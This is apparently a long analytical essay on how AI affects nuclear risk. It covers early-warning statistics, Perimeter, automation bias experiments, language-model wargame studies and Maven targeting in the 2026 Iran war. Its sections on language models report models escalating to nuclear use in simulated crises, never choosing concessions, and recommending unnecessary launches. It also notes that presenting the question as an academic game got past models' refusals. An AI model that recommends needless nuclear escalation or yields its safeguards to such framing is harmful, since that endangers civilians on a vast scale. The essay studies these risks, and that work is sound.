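Petrov's suspicion was also good statistics. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

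(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1 percent.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would rise to about 9 percent. An alarm would be as likely to be true as false only if the system gave just one false alarm in a million days, or about 2,700 years. No government could run a test long enough to show that its system was that reliable.

As with the loss of a radar, the probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raised that prior chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm from the same system would mean a 91 percent chance of attack. So if AI in conventional forces gave leaders more reason to expect an attack, it could make nuclear warning more dangerous without being part of the warning system.

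The same calculation can include Petrov's point about the five missiles. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few. Then even in the crisis, the chance of an attack drops from 91 percent to about 9 percent. A program that only judges whether each flash looks like a rocket cannot make this correction. Its designers could add a rule about the expected size of an attack, but an enemy who learned of the rule could evade it by starting with five missiles.

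### Two alarms that are really one

A second alarm from a fully independent system raises the chance of an attack to about 99 percent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.999/0.0001, or about 10,000. The odds start at 1 to 1,000,000, rise to about 1 to 100 after the first alarm, and reach about 100 to 1 after the second.

This works only if the second system is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. The table uses the same peacetime numbers to show what happens when the two systems share a weakness.

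| Chance that the second system repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (fully independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a 1 percent chance of a shared mistake cuts the value of the second alarm from near certainty to a coin toss.

Satellites and radars can check each other because they are prone to different false alarms. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like a missile launch to a satellite, for example, but it produces no radar echo. Shared training data could undo this advantage. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the Northern Lights. Its upper stages moved at about the speed and height of an American Trident missile, and the radar raised an alarm. Suppose developers had trained the software for both radars and satellites on one library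 of simulated attacks, which included Tridents but no large research rockets. A satellite watching Norway would also have detected a real rocket, and both programs might have classified it as a Trident, making the same mistake even though the sensors were independent.

Forden and colleagues think that Moscow stayed calm in 1995 because its satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. The satellites were useful because they monitored those fields rather than the rocket that had set off the alarm.

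Simulated attacks have caused false alarms even without AI. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its combat computer in training mode during a visit by a senior party official, without warning headquarters. The computer showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. According to Podvig, the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In November 1979 someone at an American command centre loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike, and missile crews prepared to launch. US leaders discovered the error when they checked the raw satellite data, which the tape had not affected.

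A system that merged all the sensor data into one assessment would make this kind of check harder unless people could still see the original data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is correct.

### More time, but fewer doubters

Horowitz gives the case for using AI anyway. If software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think and might be less tempted to fire before they were sure.

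Automation could save more time in evaluating an alarm than in detecting a launch. Software cannot shorten the minute or so in which the atmosphere hides the missile, and comparing one satellite sweep with the next already takes only seconds. After detection, several command centres evaluate the alarm and pass it on, and a program could collect the evidence for all of them at once.

But people have caught mistakes at those stages. In the mid-1970s a technical fault triggered an automatic order for Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. About 30 command centres received it, and only one obeyed. The others recognised that something was wrong.

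Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet equipment was itself a safeguard, because operators expected it to fail. A much more reliable system could weaken that expectation. If false alarms came once every 27 years, an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one, and with no experience of doubting the machine, might believe a false alarm when it came. Governments might also employ fewer watch officers, and the one who would have questioned the alarm, as Petrov did, might have lost the job.

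People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz expects early overconfidence to be followed by a "trust gap", when new military software works better than people think, and then by a period when trust roughly matches performance. During the trust gap, officers might ignore a correct message that an alarm was false. Horowitz nevertheless suggests that slightly too much distrust could be a useful hedge in missile warning.

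Automated warning can give leaders a few more minutes to decide, but it can also lead them to trust software that is wrong. The government's launch policy probably matters more than either effect. If a government waits for explosions before it retaliates, the extra minutes are not worth much, and it can still correct its misplaced trust in the software. If it plans to launch on warning, the extra time is more useful, but a mistake does more harm.

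### Are confident states more careful?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed and endurance with some loss of reliability. A country whose submarines would survive an attack has little reason to accept that tradeoff, but one that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders may think it has no choice. Conventional military uses of AI could therefore make nuclear forces easier to find and so encourage states to automate warning and launch.

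Soviet policy broadly fits this pattern. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended that the country prepare to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and the government rejected launch on warning. It was confident it could retaliate because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. But Podvig also attributes the earlier caution to Soviet radars, which could not detect missiles early enough for launch on warning to work well.

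The same history shows that confidence does not require most weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A planner who is satisfied with that has much less reason to automate than one who wants to save the whole force.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

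Soviet planners also worried that an attack would kill the leadership before it could give an order, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a semi-autonomous system. Once someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Special rockets could then transmit the launch order directly to missiles in their silos.

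Specialists disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Blair (1993) called it a "doomsday machine" that Russia kept on combat alert, with an unknown risk of accidental launch that would grow in a crisis. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, replies that Perimeter is only a communication system and has no automatic response. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes a person in a bunker with a launch button, and various safeguards. The last step seems to have required a person, but outsiders don't know how free that person would have been to refuse.

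The Soviet leadership considered going further. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had been neglected. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy it was on. The idea never won enough support, and Podvig concludes that the Soviet command system never operated this way.

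The Soviet case partly supports Horowitz's thesis, which predicts that a frightened government will move toward automation but not how far it will go. Fear of losing its leaders led the Soviet Union to automate the delivery of a launch order, but even in the tense years of the mid-1980s, it did not automate the decision to launch.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who found that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait when an alarm looks doubtful. Partly automating retaliation could therefore remove some of the pressure to act quickly on a warning, but only if the automated part never malfunctioned.

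### Poseidon and American practice

Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, is a more recent test. In theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists underwater drones among several new Russian weapons meant to get around missile defences. That suggests Russia is worried about its second-strike capability, as the thesis would predict. But Russia has well over 1,000 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles, so by most outside estimates it has little reason to worry.

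Horowitz can answer that the thesis depends on how confident Russia feels. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If the only evidence that Russia lacks confidence is that it builds autonomous nuclear weapons, the argument is circular. A fair test would need separate evidence of what Russian leaders believe, such as internal documents like Belyakov's.

Such weapons may not reduce stability. For a country with few submarines, an uncrewed one that could stay at sea for months might make retaliation more certain and ease the fear of a first strike, but nobody would be on board to notice a mistake.

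The United States, with its large and well-hidden submarine force, behaves roughly as the thesis predicts. In 2016 the head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop". Chris McGuire, a former official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he first suggested such a promise in 2021, people at the Defense Department found it odd because they could not see why anyone would hand the decision to a machine.

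But the United States has not always been cautious, and confidence in its submarines evidently does not remove the wish to act quickly. In 1979 its missile crews were ready to launch before the supposed Soviet warheads landed, even though American submarines could have retaliated later. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have also argued that the country needs its own dead hand, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond.

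### Would an automated threat work?

All these systems were meant to guarantee retaliation. A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to get its way in a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation could make the threat more believable, because no person would have to make the final decision to launch. This resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

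Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

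| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | each person read one version | each person read one version, with softer wording | each MP read both versions |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | yes, by 12.3 percentage points | yes | no, about 39% in both cases |
| Did automation reduce support for defying the threat? | yes | not significantly | yes, by about 9 points |
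| Did automation make an accident seem more likely? | yes, by over 13 points | yes | no significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the non-automated one. Overall support for military action was still between 42 and 47 percent. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not significantly increase opposition to nuclear disarmament or support for military spending. This may be because any nuclear threat from Russia already alarmed participants.

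The second study softened the threat by dropping a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the effect depends partly on how explicitly the threat removes human control.

MPs were less willing to stand firm when a computer was involved, even though they thought nuclear use equally likely in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate in the computer case, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Each MP also saw both versions, and the contrast may have encouraged different answers. The 9-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs.

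The experiment measured how targets might respond to the system, not whether a leader would build it. In the experiment, intelligence agencies announced that the system was definitely on, but a target in a real crisis would not have that assurance. The threatening government would have to prove that the system was on, and outsiders cannot see a software setting, which is also a problem with autonomous weapons. Belyakov's proposal to notify the enemy would have faced the same problem.

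The threatening government would also bear the risk of an accident. Suppose, generously, that the 9-point difference meant a 9-point higher chance that NATO stayed out, and that a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for Russia as a successful conquest would be good. Automation would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.09 of a percentage point to the risk of war. The British public in the first study thought it would raise the risk of accidental use by more than 100 times that amount. The public may be wrong, but a leader would need to be extremely sure that the system was safe.

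### Why leaders may refuse

Singer (2026), in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. The technical obstacles are serious, since there is no data from real nuclear wars and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. But Singer's main argument is political. Leaders trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, and a dictator is even less inclined to share power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

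Singer adds that armed forces do not need AI for nuclear war the way they do for conventional war. In the 2026 war with Iran, software helped US and Israeli forces follow hundreds of thousands of moving parts and choose thousands of targets. Most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions, although a secret nuclear project might not appear among them.

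This is a good answer to the idea of a president asking a computer whether to start a war. It is less convincing about a system like Perimeter, which would act when the leader was dead or out of contact. A leader who switched on such a system would be handing over a decision he did not expect to be able to make himself. The Soviet refusal of full automation supports Singer's conclusion better than a leader's vanity does, because it concerned this situation.

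Horowitz also views dictators differently. Because they often distrust their own officers, they might welcome software that leaves fewer people able to disobey a launch order. Both views could be right, since a dictator might insist on making the decision alone and still automate every step after it. The dictator would still decide whether to launch, but nobody could ignore a mistaken order the way nearly all the Soviet command centres did in the 1970s.

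Singer does not think nuclear risk is low. AI-enabled guidance helps hypersonic glide weapons steer around sensors and defences, so a country may detect them much later. This could cut decision time to under 10 minutes, from the traditional 15 to 30. A human would still decide, but would have less time to question the alarm.

### Nuclear AI in 2026

Most military investment in AI is going to areas other than nuclear operations. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on using AI to protect nuclear command systems against cyberattack. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz still treated fully automated launch as a possibility for a country like Russia, not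 as something any country had adopted.

States are more likely to use AI for warning than for launch. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, and would be especially useful for detecting attacks, as long as the president makes the final decision. Cybersecurity software can also raise false alarms, even though it has nothing to do with missiles. A false report that an enemy had broken into the nuclear command network could look like preparation for a first strike.

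## Do commanders who rely on AI advice escalate more?

Nobody has yet measured whether commanders who use AI advice escalate more than they would without it. The question matters even if a government keeps AI out of nuclear warning and launch, because AI can still shape what leaders believe about a conventional war. By the time anyone raises using nuclear weapons, software may have mapped the battlefield, estimated the enemy's next move and ranked the leaders' options. Researchers have so far studied how readily people accept a machine's advice and what language models choose in invented crises. The 2026 war with Iran adds some evidence of how armed forces use AI when they have thousands of targets to attack.

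### How software shapes a leader's view of a war

Descriptive software organises information about what is happening now. Ukraine's Delta, for example, combines data from battlefield sensors. Predictive software estimates what will happen next, such as where an enemy brigade will go. Prescriptive software recommends an action, as Israel's Gospel did when it generated targets in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists military uses of all three kinds. It notes that most such systems were still in development, although armies were already using some in war.

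Each kind of AI advice can affect a nuclear decision differently. A descriptive system might label a base as conventional although nuclear-capable launchers arrived there last week. A commander who trusts the map could then unknowingly order a strike on the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Predictive software can change a leader's estimate of the chance of being attacked, which was *p* in the earlier threshold model. If the threshold for striking first is 0.3, software that raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.35 changes the decision without recommending anything. Prescriptive software can do harm by leaving options out. A leader who receives five plans of attack, and none for a pause or a phone call, may choose the mildest attack and consider it restraint.

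Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the prediction and the recommendation both use the map, a wrong label on the map affects all three, so their agreement does little to confirm that they are right. Similarly, two alarms do little to confirm an attack if the warning systems share a weakness.

Good software could equally make a leader more cautious. A better map might show that an apparent mobilisation is only an exercise, and a better forecast might show that a planned offensive would fail. The effect on escalation therefore depends partly on how often the advice is right and whether people can tell when it is wrong.

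### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles had failed. The crews had the authority to object, but their established practice of defaulting to the automated settings gave them little reason to do so. Automation bias was only part of the cause, since Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures.

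The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Accidents like these can't show how common either mistake is. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which they could accept or ignore. Horowitz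 and Kahn randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

People's willingness to change their answer on an AI's advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of changing was 20 percent for people with the least, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong also changed their answers on AI advice more often (over 25 percent of the time) than those who got every round right (18 percent).

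This suggests that training officers briefly in AI could do more harm than not training them at all, because they might learn enough to trust a system but not enough to recognise its failures. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI differ from other people in many ways. The fall at the top of the scale also depends on few participants, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

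### Do future officers do better?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age who had attended university and taken part in the earlier survey in 2022. Their analysis of mistakes covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture.

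| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
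| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all analysed rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Armies could therefore try telling operators how a system performed in testing, and under what conditions, and teaching them to use that information, which would be fairly cheap.

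The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Their advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of AI and practice scores, neither of which had a significant effect of its own. General military training, the way West Point selects its students and the three years between the surveys could all have contributed. The study does not show that a course on AI would produce the same result in other soldiers.

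Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, so training may have to address the two mistakes separately. But the figures in the last row are hard to interpret. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The analysis may therefore include many rounds in which cadets kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

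Both experiments also made the imaginary AI wrong about half the time. A real system in late 2026 should be far better at recognising aircraft in clear pictures, and people may check it less as a result. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 80 percent of the errors, two mistakes get through in every 100 cases. If a better program is wrong in only 1 percent of cases but its users catch just 20 percent of the errors, 0.8 mistakes get through. The better program is safer overall, but each error is four times as likely to go unnoticed. This would be a good trade for routine work, but a worse one if the remaining errors were concentrated in unfamiliar situations such as a nuclear crisis.

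A more basic limitation is that nobody in these experiments decided whether to escalate. Misidentifying an aircraft can start a crisis, but identifying aircraft is a very different task from choosing how to respond to a crisis.

### Language models as heads of state

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let researchers study that choice more directly. Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) is the best-known early study. Five models played the governments of invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 preset actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises that all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, occasionally including nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model that had not been trained to favour answers people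 rated highly. Developers have replaced all five models several times since, so the study is little guide to how a current system would behave.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used much newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose what they would really do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

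Payne reports that 95 percent of the games "saw tactical nuclear use". Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see, with limited nuclear use at 450, and in 20 of the 21 games at least one side's action reached 450 or more. The 95 percent is therefore a share of games, not of the models' choices. Two options above 450 are only threats, one against major cities (850) and the other a final warning (950). Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have included an actual nuclear strike. The same paper also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, which is a separate finding.

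Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps without telling the opponent that this was an accident. In both cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action just short of full-scale war, and the rule raised it to full-scale war.

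The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 reached 450 in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of games without one. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained. Payne admits that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### The rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count toward the score. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were told that, faced with national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

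Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One was a cautious intellectual who worried about looking weak, and the other was an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk. A model that threatens nuclear war while playing the premier may simply be following its instructions.

But the rules don't fully explain the results. The models had eight options for yielding, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and never used any, even when they were losing badly. The three models also behaved quite differently from one another under the same rules. In the one game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played both sides, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

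*The Prompt War* (2025) argues more broadly that games between AI models produce patterns of escalation too complex for researchers to isolate their causes. Its alternative is to give a model a short scenario many times, changing one detail at a time, such as the number of expected civilian casualties. This loses the back-and-forth of a real crisis, but it makes causes easier to find.

### Language models as advisers

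Two studies from August 2026 used single decisions of this kind, with the models as advisers, and reached very different results.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

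The models' answers were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Two staff officers who asked the same question a minute apart might therefore bring the president different advice, with only one recommending a nuclear threat. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, since some countries have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use.

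*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a much starker decision. In the last round of a game, each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the country was certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in all 30 attempts in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

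Small changes had large effects on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended this unnecessary launch in 40 percent of attempts when asked in English and in none when asked in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English question telling the model to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, yet always recommended an unnecessary launch in the English version of Touchent's. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game with a fixed winner. That framing is the obvious explanation for the difference. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model's "willingness to use nuclear weapons" without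 saying who asked and how.

The gap between Payne's 95 percent and the 2 percent in the benchmark is also smaller than it looks, because one figure counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

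1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent.

A recommendation that is rare in any one decision can become likely to appear at least once over many decisions. The rules of the game, the opponents' behaviour and the wider range of actions that Payne counted could explain the rest of the difference.

There is little evidence on whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues had no human participants, but they mention a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which the models' responses to a US-China crisis could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. That study used older models and had no nuclear options. Even the 2026 studies used models that developers had superseded by December. Newer models are more capable, but they are not necessarily more restrained or consistent, since a capable strategist can also be aggressive.

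### Why the adviser's advice is only part of the answer

When a model plays a head of state, its choices are carried out, but a leader who is only advised by a model can ignore the advice, question it or ask someone else. The model's effect on escalation then depends on how much its advice changes the leader's decision.

Suppose a leader has a probability *h* of escalating without advice, and the software recommends escalation with probability *a*. A leader who would have held back follows a recommendation to escalate with probability *f*. A leader who would have escalated follows a recommendation to hold back with probability *g*. If the advice does not depend on what the leader was already inclined to do, the software changes the probability of escalation by

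(1 − *h*) × *a* × *f* − *h* × (1 − *a*) × *g*.

Suppose *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.2, so the software recommends escalation twice as often as the leader would choose it alone. If *f* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.3, the change is 0.018 − 0.024 = −0.006. The probability of escalation falls from 10 to 9.4 percent because the leader is more open to advice to hold back than to advice to escalate. If *f* is 0.3 instead, the probability rises from 10 to 13 percent. The same software can therefore make escalation more or less likely, depending on the leader who uses it.

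The simulations estimate *a*, but only for particular wordings. The aircraft experiments measured something like *f* and *g*, but for a question with a correct answer and no political consequences. Nobody has measured all four quantities for the same leaders and the same software. The formula also leaves out how the leader frames the request, and a president who asks how to recapture an island will get different advice from one who asks whether to try.

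Simulations in which models play heads of state are more relevant to predicting what an enemy will do. Planners might use a language model to play the enemy in a wargame. Payne recommends such simulations for research if researchers first check them against human behaviour. If the model never makes concessions, as in Payne's games, planners may conclude that the real enemy would not either. They would then overestimate *p* in the threshold model, and a first strike would look more reasonable than it was.

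### AI targeting in the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System. This software, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

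With fewer staff, each target gets less human attention. Suppose 1,000 targets need approval in a day and each staff member works 12 hours. A staff of 2,000 could give each target 24 hours of one person's time, while a staff of 20 could give it about 14 minutes. The real division of work is not public, and software can do much of the checking, but a person still has to catch the software's mistakes.

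On the first day of the war, American air strikes hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children, citing an investigation by Drop Site News, though other counts differ slightly. President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, but NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible.

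AI's role in the attack is much less certain. Most of the public detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on unnamed officials. As NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* summarises it, the school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had once occupied. American records still classified the site as military almost a decade after the school opened. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the software.

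The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that, according to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The former CIA director David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision with help from AI. That is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because automation bias is a problem when a human makes the final decision. Palantir says nothing shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

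If Bloomberg's account is right, the original mistake was an outdated record that software did not create. Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a mistake the US government blamed partly on outdated maps. A slower process with more analysts might have caught the mistake in Minab, but the Belgrade bombing shows it might not have.

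It is also unclear whether "over-reliance" means that individual officers trusted Maven too much or that their orders told them to. Kahn and colleagues stress this distinction. They think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to check its suggested targets were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. Training officers to be sceptical would do little if their orders require them to move quickly.

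The Iran war is therefore better evidence about error than about escalation. Political leaders had already decided to attack, and nobody has shown that Maven made them more willing to do so. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, an outdated record might fail to show that a base had recently received nuclear warheads. Software could recommend the base as one of a thousand ordinary targets for the first day of attacks, and the commander who approved the list might not learn about the warheads until the enemy responded.

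## Can investment in conventional military AI be justified despite the nuclear risk?

Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had once taken more than 2,000, which helps explain why armed forces want more AI. A government that takes the nuclear dangers seriously can still defend this spending by arguing that the benefits outweigh the dangers for most uses, and that it can restrict the uses where they don't.

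### The case for investing

The main argument for investment is that it could strengthen conventional deterrence. A country that cannot stop an invasion with conventional forces must either accept defeat or threaten to use nuclear weapons. NATO was in roughly this position for much of the Cold War, when it expected Soviet-led armies to outnumber its own and planned to use nuclear weapons first if they broke through. If cheap autonomous drones could stop an invading army, the defender would have less need to make that threat, and the attacker would have less reason to invade. Preventing the war would also prevent most of the situations in which conventional AI could lead to nuclear use, such as a strike on a satellite used by both conventional and nuclear forces or a hunt for submarines.

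The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, says that autonomous weapons let a country make credible threats at low cost, without large-scale mobilisation. Avoiding such mobilisation could calm a crisis, because it alarms rivals, but could also give them less warning of a real attack.

Most military AI has little to do with attacks. According to Singer's essay in AI Frontiers, armed forces use most of their AI in support roles such as medicine and logistics, which make up over 90 percent of military jobs. Such uses date back to at least the 1990s, when an American program called DART helped to plan the transport of people and supplies, according to the Belfer Center.

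Failures in these roles usually have limited effects. Suppose a maintenance program saves an air force $100 million a year but wrongly grounds a squadron once a year, at a cost of $20 million. The program is still worth having, and engineers can study each mistake and make the next one less likely. Conventional failures can be much worse, as in the strike on the school in Minab, but the harm there did not spread beyond one site, and investigators could examine what had gone wrong.

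A country that holds back alone may also put itself at a military disadvantage. If CSIS is right that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, an army without it needs three to four times as many drones to achieve the same number of successful strikes. Few governments would ask their soldiers to accept that disadvantage for a small and uncertain reduction in nuclear risk.

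### Why nuclear command is a worse investment

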